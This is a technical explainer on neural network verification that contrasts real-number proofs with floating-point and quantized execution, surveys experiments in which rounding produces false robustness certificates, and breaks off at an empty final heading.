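# Verifying neural networks as they run: real-number proofs, floating-point execution and quantization

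## What verifiers prove and how computers round

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. Engineers want such proofs where a single wrong output can do serious harm. A much-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers tried replacing a lookup table of over 2 GB with 45 small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that 42 of these networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Research groups now compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which in 2026 ranked thirteen tools on problems from image classification to power grids.

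Nearly all of these tools treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the network on the aircraft computes with rounded ones. The competition's organizers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describe real arithmetic as "implicitly assumed by many verification algorithms" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Whether this assumption does any harm depends on how the proofs work and how computers round.

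### Networks, margins and certificates

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(a) = max(0, a), so a layer computes max(0, Wz + b). The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and returns one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The network's real-number semantics is the mathematical function these formulas define, without any rounding. Its execution is what a given machine and software actually compute, including rounding.

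Verifiers most often check robustness, which is defined for a given input x₀ and distance ε. The margin at an input x is the score of the class predicted for x₀ minus the score of a competing class. The network is robust at x₀ if the margin over every competing class stays positive for every x within ε of x₀. For images, ε usually limits how much each pixel value may change, though some work uses Euclidean distance instead. The same methods handle many other properties that require a linear inequality on the outputs to hold over a region of inputs.

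A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and "true" certifies that the property holds for every input in the region. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions: a verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" whenever the search fails is complete, because a true property has no counterexample, but it may also certify false properties because the search can miss counterexamples. Safety depends on soundness, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

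Whether a verifier is sound or complete depends on whether the claim is about the network's real-number function or its execution on a computer. A verifier can be sound for the function but unsound for the execution, and most published soundness proofs cover only the function.

### How the proofs work

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. To verify a network with one, the user writes the network as equations, the input region as inequalities, and the negation of the property as one more constraint. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. The simplex method handles the linear parts. It keeps a table of equations and repeatedly solves one of them for a different variable until all variables lie within their bounds or the table rules that out. A ReLU isn't linear, but it has two linear cases, y = x and y = 0, so a naive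 solver splits each neuron into these cases and may have to solve 2^n linear problems for n neurons. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10^90 problems. Katz and colleagues avoid most of the splitting with a solver that lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate y = max(0, x), repairs the violation, and splits only when the same neuron has needed five repairs. They found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough. The worst case is still exponential (they show that the problem is NP-complete), and checking one property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computation.

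Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here the expression is the margin, and a positive minimum proves robustness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, take a neuron y = max(0, x) whose input lies in a known range [L, U] around zero and encode it with one binary variable a and four inequalities:

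y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x − L(1 − a),  y ≤ U·a

These constraints force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose optimal value is a lower bound on the margin. It then branches on the binary variables until the gap between the best solution and the best bound falls below a set tolerance, a stopping rule described in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026). A neuron whose range doesn't cross zero needs no binary variable, so tight ranges save a lot of work. On one handwritten-digit classifier, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges over all valid images instead of over the ε-region.

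Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each value, layer by layer. For example, if z₁ lies in [0, 2] and z₂ in [1, 3], then z₁ − z₂ lies in [−3, 1], and the ReLU of that lies in [0, 1]. This method doesn't account for z₁ and z₂ depending on the same input, so the ranges widen quickly with depth. Better methods bound each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. Over an input range [L, U], the upper line runs from (L, 0) to (U, U), and the lower can be y = 0 or y = z. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how to replace the last ReLUs with their lines, combine the result into one linear expression in the previous layer's values, and repeat until only the network's input remains. The minimum of that expression over the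 ε-region is easy to compute. If it is positive, the network is robust, but otherwise the result is inconclusive because the lines may be too loose.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best relaxation that treats layers one at a time, and it improved only slightly on an existing relaxed verifier. The smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the existing verifier could prove safe. Current tools close this gap by combining methods. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a GPU, splits the problem where the bounds are too weak, and bounds the pieces again.

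These methods rely on algebra that is valid for real numbers. Simplex adds multiples of one equation to another, and merging lines across layers collects the coefficient of each input from thousands of separate terms. Both operations regroup sums, which doesn't change their values over the reals. The methods also rely on the fact that, over the reals, a ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces, each of which linear constraints describe exactly. Rounding turns the network into a staircase that can jump wherever some intermediate result rounds differently. A solver that had to treat each step as a separate piece could not finish in a practical amount of time.

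SMT solvers can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Jia and Rinard (2020) observe in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that those used for neural networks don't, for efficiency reasons. Until recently, users couldn't even request exact modeling in VNN-LIB, the field's common specification language. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no way to state which kind of numbers a query is about.

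### Floating point

A floating-point number has the form s × 2^e, where the significand s has a sign and a fixed number p of binary digits, and the exponent e comes from a limited range. Floating-point numbers between two neighbouring powers of two are evenly spaced, and the spacing doubles at each power. Float32 has p = 24, so its numbers are 1 apart between 2^23 and 2^24. Between 2^24 and 2^25 they are 2 apart, so float32 cannot represent 16,777,217, which is 2^24 + 1.

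When the exact result of an operation falls in a gap, the machine has to pick a neighbour. The default rule, round-to-nearest with ties to even, picks the closer one, and at an exact halfway point picks the neighbour whose last significand digit is 0. The relative error of one rounded operation is then at most u = 2^-p, the unit roundoff. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states the usual error model for an operation ∘ that does not overflow:

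fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η,  with |δ| ≤ u

Here fl marks the computed result, and η accounts for the rounding error in products and quotients too close to zero for the format's normal exponent range. In float32, η is at most 2^-150 in magnitude.

| Format | Significand bits p | Exponent bits | u | First whole number with no exact representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 11 | 2^-53 | 2^53 + 1 |
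| float32 | 24 | 8 | 2^-24 | 16,777,217 |
| float16 | 11 | 5 | 2^-11 | 2,049 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2^-8 | 257 |

The values of p include a leading 1 that the hardware doesn't store. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. Bfloat16 has about the same range as float32, up to roughly 3 × 10^38, but less than three decimal digits of precision. Float16 is more precise but overflows above 65,504.

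Because every operation rounds its result, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. Szász and colleagues give the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which in float64 equals 0 when evaluated from left to right but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A single neuron may sum thousands of terms, and the software library or the chip determines the summation order (how the additions are ordered and bracketed). Two correct implementations of one network can therefore return different scores for the same input.

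### Integer quantization

Many deployed networks avoid floating point altogether. A quantized network stores weights and activations as small integers, typically 8-bit ones from −128 to 127, together with a scale S and a zero point Z. The integer q stands for the real number S(q − Z), so Z represents zero.

In real arithmetic, a neuron with inputs 0.75 and 0.30 and weights 0.5 and −0.2 outputs 0.375 − 0.06 = 0.315. If the inputs have scale 0.01 and zero point −128, which cover the range from 0 to 2.55, they become the integers −53 and −98. If the weights have scale 0.005 and zero point 0, they become 100 and −40. The hardware subtracts the zero points, multiplies, and adds the products in a wide accumulator, usually of 32 bits, to get 75 × 100 − 30 × 40 = 6,300. One unit in the accumulator is worth 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, so the sum represents exactly 0.315.

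The next layer also takes 8-bit integers, say with scale 0.02 and zero point −128. The hardware therefore rescales 6,300 by multiplying it by 0.00005/0.02 = 0.0025, which gives 15.75. It rounds this to 16 and adds the zero point to get −112, which stands for 0.32. Chips without floating-point units approximate the factor 0.0025 with an integer multiplication followed by a shift, for instance 164/2^16. Finally, the hardware clamps any result outside the range −128 to 127 to the nearer end. With these settings −128 stands for zero, so clamping a negative sum performs the ReLU without an extra operation.

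Integer addition is exact in any order as long as the accumulator doesn't overflow, and with 8-bit operands a 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of more than 65,000 products. This is presumably why Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a way to eliminate floating-point issues. But quantization still rounds the stored weights and the result of each rescaling step, with errors far larger than those of float32. In the example, 0.315 became 0.32. The quantized network is therefore a different function from the original, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it.

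### A margin that disappears

A small example shows how floating-point rounding can affect a proof. Suppose the last layer of a network computes the margin between two classes as the sum of 2^24, x and −2^24, where x is the input and the large terms come from neurons with constant output. Let x range over [0.5, 1], all inputs within ε = 0.25 of 0.75. (Szász and colleagues use only x = 1.)

Over the real numbers, the margin equals x, so it is at least 0.5 and the network is robust. Any of the methods above proves this. Interval arithmetic, for example, gives [2^24 + 0.5, 2^24 + 1] after the first addition and [0.5, 1] after the subtraction.

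In float32, evaluating the expression from left to right, as (2^24 + x) − 2^24, returns 0 for every x in the range. The nearest float32 values to 2^24 + x are 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. For x below 1, the sum rounds to 2^24 because it is closer. At x = 1, the two are equally close, and the tie rounds to 2^24 because its last significand digit is 0. In float64, the numbers just above 2^24 are 2^-28 apart, and the same expression returns x exactly for every x that float32 can represent. Float32 also returns x if the machine adds the two large terms first.

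Each operation in the failing run stays within its error limit. The addition has a relative error of at most 1/(2^24 + 1), slightly under u, and the subtraction is exact. The result is still off by 100 per cent, because the error was small only relative to the large term, which the subtraction removes. A margin of 0 is a tie and might still go to the right class, but subtracting another 0.25 at the end makes the float32 margin −0.25 on every input, while the real margin is at least 0.25. Ordinary training is unlikely to put a 2^24 next to a 0.5. The example uses 2^24 to make the loss total, but milder losses occur whenever a sum mixes large and small terms that nearly cancel.

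Murray distinguishes two places where a certification method has to account for rounding, one of which is the network's execution. A verifier that computes with exact fractions will correctly certify the margin (2^24 + x) − 2^24 for the real-number function, but the certificate is false for every input in the region once the network runs in float32 from left to right. More precision in the verifier doesn't help, because its result for the real-number function was already correct.

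The other place where rounding matters is the verifier's own arithmetic. Katz and colleagues prove their method sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but run it in double precision (float64) because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They measure the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuild the table of equations if the error exceeds 10^-6, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. For example, suppose a different network has the margin 0.25 − ((2^24 + x) − 2^24). Its real value lies between −0.75 and −0.25, so the network is wrong on the whole region. A verifier that evaluates its bounds in float32, from left to right and without outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up), gets 0.25 and issues a certificate. If the network also runs in float32 in that order, its margin is 0.25 too, so the certificate happens to be true of the execution,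 though it is false of the function that the verifier was meant to analyse. In float64, the same network fails on every input in the region.

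## Stating which computation is to be verified

Suppose a network computes the margin (2^24 + x) − 2^24. This equals x over the reals, but in float32 its value depends on the summation order. A claim to have verified the network therefore means little unless it specifies whether it covers real arithmetic or float32 arithmetic with a particular summation order.

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the real-number function with parameters θ, and r(x; θ, E) for what the deployment environment E computes. E includes everything that affects the result, such as the number format, rounding mode, hardware, libraries and order of operations. The two agree exactly only when the format can represent every intermediate result, which is rare. Their parameters may also differ, because the format may not represent θ exactly.

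### How the statement changes

Szász and colleagues first append a layer that turns the scores into margins. A robustness claim about the function then reads

f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D,

where D contains all real inputs within ε of x₀. The corresponding claim about the running network is

z ≥ 0 for every x in D ∩ X and every z in r(x; θ, E).

Here X is the set of inputs that the environment can represent. Float32 has 8,388,609 numbers from 0.5 to 1, and a real-number verifier may find a counterexample between two of them, such as 1/√2, that the running network can never receive. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that real-number verifiers have produced counterexamples on competition benchmarks that do not exist in floating point. Rounding also makes the edge of the region ambiguous, because x₀ + ε is usually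 not representable and testing whether x lies within ε of x₀ can also introduce rounding error. Jia and Rinard count an image as inside the region only if it passes that test in both float32 and float64.

The output r is a set because an environment may not compute the same way every time. It contains every output that has a nonzero probability of occurring. Suppose E uses float32 and may add the three terms of the example in any order. For x = 0.75, adding from left to right gives 0, and cancelling the large terms first gives 0.75. The remaining order, (x − 2^24) + 2^24, gives 1, because −16,777,215.25 rounds to −16,777,215. So r(0.75) = {0, 0.75, 1}, and a proof has to cover all three values.

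Rounding also makes the choice between z ≥ 0 and z > 0 matter. The example's real margin satisfies both, but the left-to-right result of 0 satisfies only z ≥ 0. Rounding can also hide an error. If the two classes are swapped, the real margin is −x and the network is wrong on the whole region, but the computed margin is still 0 and satisfies z ≥ 0. The software's tie-breaking rule then determines which class the network outputs, so the claim should either specify that rule or require z > 0.

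A property that holds over the real numbers can fail in floating-point execution even without a long sum. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases over the reals. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in float32 it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at the x three float32 steps higher. At the larger x, adding 1 brings the denominator to just over 16, where float32 numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator.

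### Three possible targets

A proof can be about the real-number function, about one fixed execution, or about every execution that the environment allows.

A proof about the real-number function needs only the architecture and the weights. Its main advantage is scale, since Manino and colleagues report that current verifiers can handle some networks with more than a million neurons. Such a proof is useful for comparing networks or verifiers. It can also be combined with a deviation bound (a limit on how far the executed output can lie from the real-number output) to support a claim about the executed network. Roy and colleagues want users to accept the limits of such a proof explicitly. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query whose variables have the type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding. A query with the type float32 concerns the executed network, but the type does not specify the summation order.

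Verifying one fixed execution is sensible for an embedded controller whose program and processor stay the same after certification. The verifier must know the order in which the program adds the terms of every sum. If ordinary interval arithmetic with outward rounding follows the same order and uses the same number format, it is sound for that execution. Szász and colleagues prove this for sums by induction. Suppose the computed values x and y lie in [a, b] and [c, d]. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the computed x + y, in any rounding mode, lies between a + c rounded down and b + d rounded up. The range therefore still contains the computed value after each addition. A library update that changes the order of a single sum invalidates the proof.

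If a network runs on rented GPUs or customers' own devices, a proof must cover every execution the environment allows, not just one summation order. In float32, interval arithmetic on (1 + 1) + 2^24 gives an interval containing only 2^24 + 2, because no step needs rounding, but (2^24 + 1) + 1 gives 2^24, which is outside that interval. A simple sorting rule doesn't reliably find the worst case either. Szász and colleagues give the example of adding 2^24 and three copies of 1.25. Adding the largest number first gives 2^24 + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2^24 + 4, so a lower bound computed in decreasing order can be too high. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard in general.

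The alternative is a deviation bound that holds for any order of addition. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network outputs within error tolerances, shows that when n terms are added in sequence, the error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. The same bound holds for every other order because no term passes through more than n − 1 additions. In the running example, the bound is about 4, although the largest actual error is 1 and the margin can be as small as 0.5. A verifier using this bound could not certify the network even if the machine always cancelled the large terms first.

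### What changes an execution

| What varies | How it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Number format | Sets the size of each rounding error. Some GPUs also shorten float32 inputs before multiplying them. |
| Summation order | Produces different intermediate sums, which round differently. |
| Parallel reduction | Splits a sum among processors. Some routines combine the parts in whatever order they finish. |
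| Batch size (inputs processed together) | Leads the library to split sums differently. |
| Convolution algorithm | Replaces a sum with another formula that is equal only over the reals. |
| Fused multiply-add | Rounds ab + c once instead of twice. |
| Flushing to zero | Replaces numbers below the normal range (2^-126 in float32) with 0. |
| Compiler and runtime | Reorder operations, merge layers or select another algorithm. |
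| Mathematical library | Approximates functions such as tanh, with small differences between libraries. |

Fused multiply-add can change the result of even a two-step calculation, such as a² − (1 + 2^-11) in float32. Let a = 1 + 2^-12, so that a² is exactly 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24. Separate instructions round a² to 1 + 2^-11 before subtracting, and return 0. A fused instruction rounds only after the subtraction and returns 2^-24. A compiler may choose either version for the same line of source code.

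The choice of convolution algorithm can change the intermediate values themselves, as well as the order in which they are added. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The Winograd algorithm handles a block of positions together, first combining inputs with each other and weights with each other, which saves multiplications but increases numerical error. In the version that Jia and Rinard tested, a 5 × 5 grid of weights turns a 13 × 13 block of inputs into 9 × 9 outputs. Computing these directly takes 2,025 multiplications per channel, while Winograd's central step takes 169. A verifier that covers every order of the direct sum can therefore still miss Winograd's output.

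Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the verified model and the running program the "implementation gap". Verifiers usually read a network in ONNX, an exchange format to which engineers convert the original model. This conversion is still largely manual and unverified, and an ONNX file doesn't specify the order of operations. Most publications nevertheless assume that a guarantee for the ONNX model carries over to the original. Cordeiro and colleagues list seven reasons why results differ between platforms, most of which appear in the table. One that doesn't, randomness in training, produces a different network rather than a different execution of the same one. They also cite accuracy differences of 2.9% for a training run repeated on different platforms and 6% for a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise. Neither number isolates the effect of rounding on a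 fixed network. Their main argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because a verifier can't reproduce an order of operations that the ONNX file doesn't specify.

A deployed network can differ from the intended one for reasons other than rounding. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 issues with silent errors in software that runs large language models, and attributes about 19% to numerical precision alone. The rest stem from the framework, the model's code or the GPU routines.

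### How large the differences are

Jia and Rinard compared five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, on the full MNIST test set of handwritten digits. They examined only the first layer's output, using a CPU version based on matrix multiplication as the reference. Even after this single linear step, the implementations usually had different patterns of error.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for matrix multiplication on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. With Nvidia's float32 routines, none of seven test cases produced identical bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99% of the output values differed, but the largest differences were only 3 × 10^-7 to 5 × 10^-6 of the output's scale.

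Differences this small change a prediction only when the margin is also small, as *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out for medical image models. Language models are more vulnerable because they pick one token (a word or part of one) after another, often from candidates with nearly equal scores, and one changed token can alter all the text that follows. Most recent measurements therefore concern language models, but classifiers also use matrix multiplication.

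Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic every configuration would have given the same answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME'24 mathematics exam, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and 0 in float32. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in float32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so it chose a different word.

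Even on a single machine, identical requests can give different results. According to Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to server load. A busy server groups more requests into a batch, and the batch size affects how GPU routines split their sums (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). zhu-weijie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) summarizes the lab's experiment, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. After the lab switched to routines whose order of operations doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were the same.

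### Fixing the order

Those routines still give different results on different GPU models. Cooper and colleagues remove this difference for linear layers with a set of routines called ReproFuse. It uses standard fused multiply-add instructions, which return the same bits on every GPU for the same operands. It avoids tensor cores, the GPU's fast matrix units, because their internal rounding is undocumented and changes between hardware generations. It splits each long sum into fixed segments and adds the partial results in a fixed order, which is the same for every batch size up to 64.

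ReproFuse also avoids autotuning, in which software times several variants of a routine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran an autotuner on the three GPUs (A100, L40S and H100), it selected the same variant on all of them for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the selected variant for 1 of the 9. With ReproFuse, all seven test cases gave identical bits on the three GPUs. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than an earlier float32 method by Yuan and colleagues. That earlier method makes differences rare but doesn't rule them out.

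With such routines, the environment allows only one execution of the layers they cover, and a verifier could follow its fixed order. Attention, normalization and the remaining operations still run on ordinary code, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to a whole language model.

Cooper and colleagues also found that the GPUs sometimes received different inputs, because one model's prompt template inserts the current date and some tests ran past midnight. This difference, which has nothing to do with arithmetic, was enough to make outputs diverge on as many as 37.6% of prompts.

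### What to record

Szász and colleagues list the processor, graphics card, driver, operating system and library versions of their test machine. That is a good start, but it doesn't by itself reveal the summation order. A verification report should contain:

- the exact model file and weights, with the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which Roy and colleagues say people sometimes omit;
- the target of the proof (the real-number function, one fixed execution or every execution of a described environment);
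- the property, including the choice between > and ≥ and the rule for ties;
- the input region, with any preprocessing and the treatment of its edges;
- the number formats for storage, multiplication and accumulation, the rounding mode, and whether the machine flushes small numbers to zero;
- the hardware, number of devices and batch sizes, and the versions and settings of the driver, compiler and libraries;
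- the order of operations and the convolution algorithm, or the full set that the environment may use, and how the engineers established this;
- the verifier's version and the arithmetic it used.

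## Testing a real-number proof against the running network

An engineer can test a real-number certificate against the running network by searching the certified region for an input that the deployed software misclassifies.

Standard adversarial attacks are poorly suited to this test because they follow the gradient of the margin towards a wrong answer, and rounding errors don't necessarily follow that gradient, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Blind search is impractical too, since a single input value can take about 2^17 float64 values between 10 and 10 + 2^-32. The errors can also be at the edge of the certified region. One of their linear classifiers had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 around an image of a digit, but misclassified another image at a distance of 333.6087764918924. A useful test therefore starts from a case where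 the proof barely holds, so that a tiny error can break it.

### Darkening an image until the proof barely holds

Jia and Rinard built such a test for MIPVerify, the complete MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, which certifies an image if the smallest margin in the ε-region is positive. For an ordinary test image, that margin may be much larger than rounding error, so Jia and Rinard darken the image, multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1, until MIPVerify only just certifies it.

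Suppose an image has a single pixel x, the margin is x − 0.3, and ε = 0.1. The smallest margin within ε of x₀ is x₀ − 0.4. For x₀ = 0.8, this is 0.4, which no plausible rounding error could cancel. Multiplying the pixel by α = 0.5000001 gives 0.40000008 and reduces the smallest margin to 0.00000008. The certificate is still correct over the reals, but an error of 10^-7 in the executed margin can reverse the answer.

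Such a borderline image always exists, because the real-number function is continuous. Let f(x₀) be the smallest margin within ε of x₀. Moving x₀ slightly moves the region slightly, so f is continuous too. If f is positive at one image and negative at another, then along any path between them it takes every value in between, including positive values arbitrarily close to zero. This holds for any network that robustly assigns some image to a class and doesn't assign every image to that class, so better training can only move the boundary, not remove it.

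Darkening is a convenient path because it ends at a black image, so it must cross the boundary unless the network also robustly assigns black to the starting class. Jia and Rinard find the crossing by binary search, stopping when MIPVerify certifies the image at α but not at a value less than 10^-7 lower. The MILP solver often becomes extremely slow this close to the boundary. When it exceeds a time limit, Jia and Rinard divide the remaining interval into 16 parts and try those instead.

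### Searching around the worst input

The next step is to use the verifier to find the worst input in the region. Jia and Rinard subtract a tolerance τ from the margin by changing a bias in the last layer. They look for two values of τ, less than 10^-7 apart, where MIPVerify certifies the image with the smaller value and returns a counterexample with the larger. According to MIPVerify's calculations, the margin at that counterexample, x₁, is within 10^-7 of the smallest in the region. In the one-pixel example, x₁ is about 0.30000008.

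The last step runs on the actual implementation. A program adds random amounts of up to 2 × 10^-7 to the pixels in a small patch of x₁, moves any pixel that has left the region back inside, and keeps the change if the executed margin falls. It sweeps the whole image this way up to 1,000 times. Random changes work because the executed scores are irregular at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to 10^-6, the scores fluctuated irregularly, although in real arithmetic they would have changed linearly because no ReLU switched between its two linear cases.

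They ran the attack on two small convolutional networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, one for MNIST (ε = 0.1) and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (ε = 2/255). The verifier took most of the running time, so they sampled only 32 certified test images from each dataset. Testing each image with five implementations of convolution gave 320 cases, and the attack found a false certificate in 82.

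| Implementation of convolution | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) | Total (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 | 32 |

Winograd convolution, which has the largest numerical error of the five implementations, failed in half of its cases. But none of the five was safe, so choosing a more accurate one only reduces the problem. Because the implementations differ, testing one also doesn't show that another is safe.

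The attack's failure in the other 238 cases doesn't mean that the certificates were true. Jia and Rinard attribute these failures to verifier timeouts, which stopped the search for x₁ too early, and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the implementation's. In both situations the last step may start from an input with a large executed margin, which was 3.7 in one case. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of these, the network already misclassified the input that MIPVerify had returned, so no further steps were needed. The largest starting margin from which the attack succeeded was 3.2 × 10^-4.

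The 26% success rate therefore depends on the search and on images chosen to be borderline, so it isn't an estimate of how often a certificate for an ordinary photograph is false.

### Unaltered images at a borderline radius

Jin and colleagues keep the test image unchanged and choose a borderline radius instead. Starting from each MNIST image, they move in small steps towards the decision boundary until the network misclassifies the result. They then measure the Euclidean distance from the original image to the misclassified one and run a verifier with that distance as the radius. The verifier should never certify this radius, because the region it defines contains a misclassified image. On a normally trained network with 100 hidden neurons, a MILP verifier certified it for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or nearly 16%.

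That number may be too high because they computed the distance in floating point, so some of the misclassified images could lie very slightly outside the region. They repeated the attack with a guaranteed upper limit on the distance for linear classifiers, but not for neural networks. The success rate fell from around 50% to around 5% on linear classifiers with random weights, and the highest rate on any of 45 linear classifiers trained on MNIST fell from 23% to 0.16%.

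Even so, the experiment matters for the common practice of reporting the largest radius that a verifier can certify for each image, which researchers find by trying one radius after another. This search makes every reported certificate borderline, even though nobody has altered the image.

### Whether a loose verifier is safe

MIPVerify is exact up to numerical error, so it can certify an image whose smallest margin is almost zero. Incomplete verifiers use loose bounds, so they need a larger margin to certify an image. Jia and Rinard tried one, the bound-propagation verifier CROWN, on their MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the 32 darkened versions. Its bounds were apparently loose enough to cover the rounding error.

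This protection is accidental, and it can disappear when the bounds are tight. Jin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden neuron to keep its ReLUs active, which left little or no looseness in the bounds. In 2,078 attempts on this network, they obtained 53 false certificates from β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network that makes CROWN itself issue false certificates.

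Murray tested the idea more strictly, on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses a loose bound. It certifies an image if every margin exceeds Lε, where L is an upper limit on how fast that margin can change with the input. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and its developers have formally proved the program correct for real-number networks, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network's execution. Murray ran three ordinarily trained networks (for MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion MNIST, and CIFAR-10) and rounded every operation individually to the nearest representable number.

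Murray's first search looks for any counterexample, at any radius. It uses a standard attack to cross the decision boundary from a test image, then bisects the line back towards that image. This is meant to find two neighbouring points, x and x′, that the executed network classifies differently even though the certifier accepts x at a radius equal to the distance between them. The search then moves x outwards to make that radius as large as possible. He stopped after finding 30 pairs per network and confirmed each pair in exact arithmetic.

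| Format of the execution | Radii at which counterexamples appeared |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float16 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |

The radii grow roughly in step with the unit roundoff, as they should if rounding is the cause. If L = 10 and ε = 4 × 10^-8, the certifier needs a margin of only 4 × 10^-7, and a rounding error of 10^-6 in the scores can reverse a margin that small. So even a loose certifier that uses exact arithmetic issues false certificates for ordinary networks.

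For float32, however, these radii have no practical importance. The networks' standard radii are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times larger. A camera with 8-bit pixels couldn't produce two different images so close together, because one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Float16 is more concerning because its largest counterexample radius is more than two brightness levels of one pixel and about a fifteenth of the smallest standard radius.

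### Ordinary images at the standard radius

A user of the certifier would want to know whether any certified test image has a misclassified neighbour within the standard radius. Murray's second search looks for such pairs, in which both images must have 8-bit pixels. For each certified image, the program runs a 200-step adversarial attack from five starting points, rounds every intermediate result to the nearest 8-bit image inside the region, and classifies it with the float32 network. It found no counterexample on any of the three networks, although the certifier accepts about 96% of the MNIST test images, 84% of the Fashion MNIST images and 46% of the CIFAR-10 images.

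The size of the margins explains this. Suppose again that L = 10 and ε = 0.3, and that an image has a margin of 5. The image passes because the certifier allows for a fall of 3 inside the region and so requires a margin above 3. If the margin really falls by at most 1, rounding would have to shift the margins by 4 in total to produce a counterexample, and float32 errors in such networks are tiny.

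The two experiments are therefore compatible. Jia and Rinard showed, on every implementation they tried, that a certificate can be false when the smallest margin is comparable to the rounding error. Murray's experiment suggests that most certificates for ordinarily trained float32 networks at standard radii have margins much larger than the rounding error. So I expect most published float32 robustness percentages to hold, except those based on the largest certifiable radius. But the certifier never checks the size of the rounding errors, so its output can't distinguish a safe network from an unsafe one. Murray showed this by altering the same three networks so that certificates for ordinary test images fail at the standard radii.

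### Why finding nothing is not a proof

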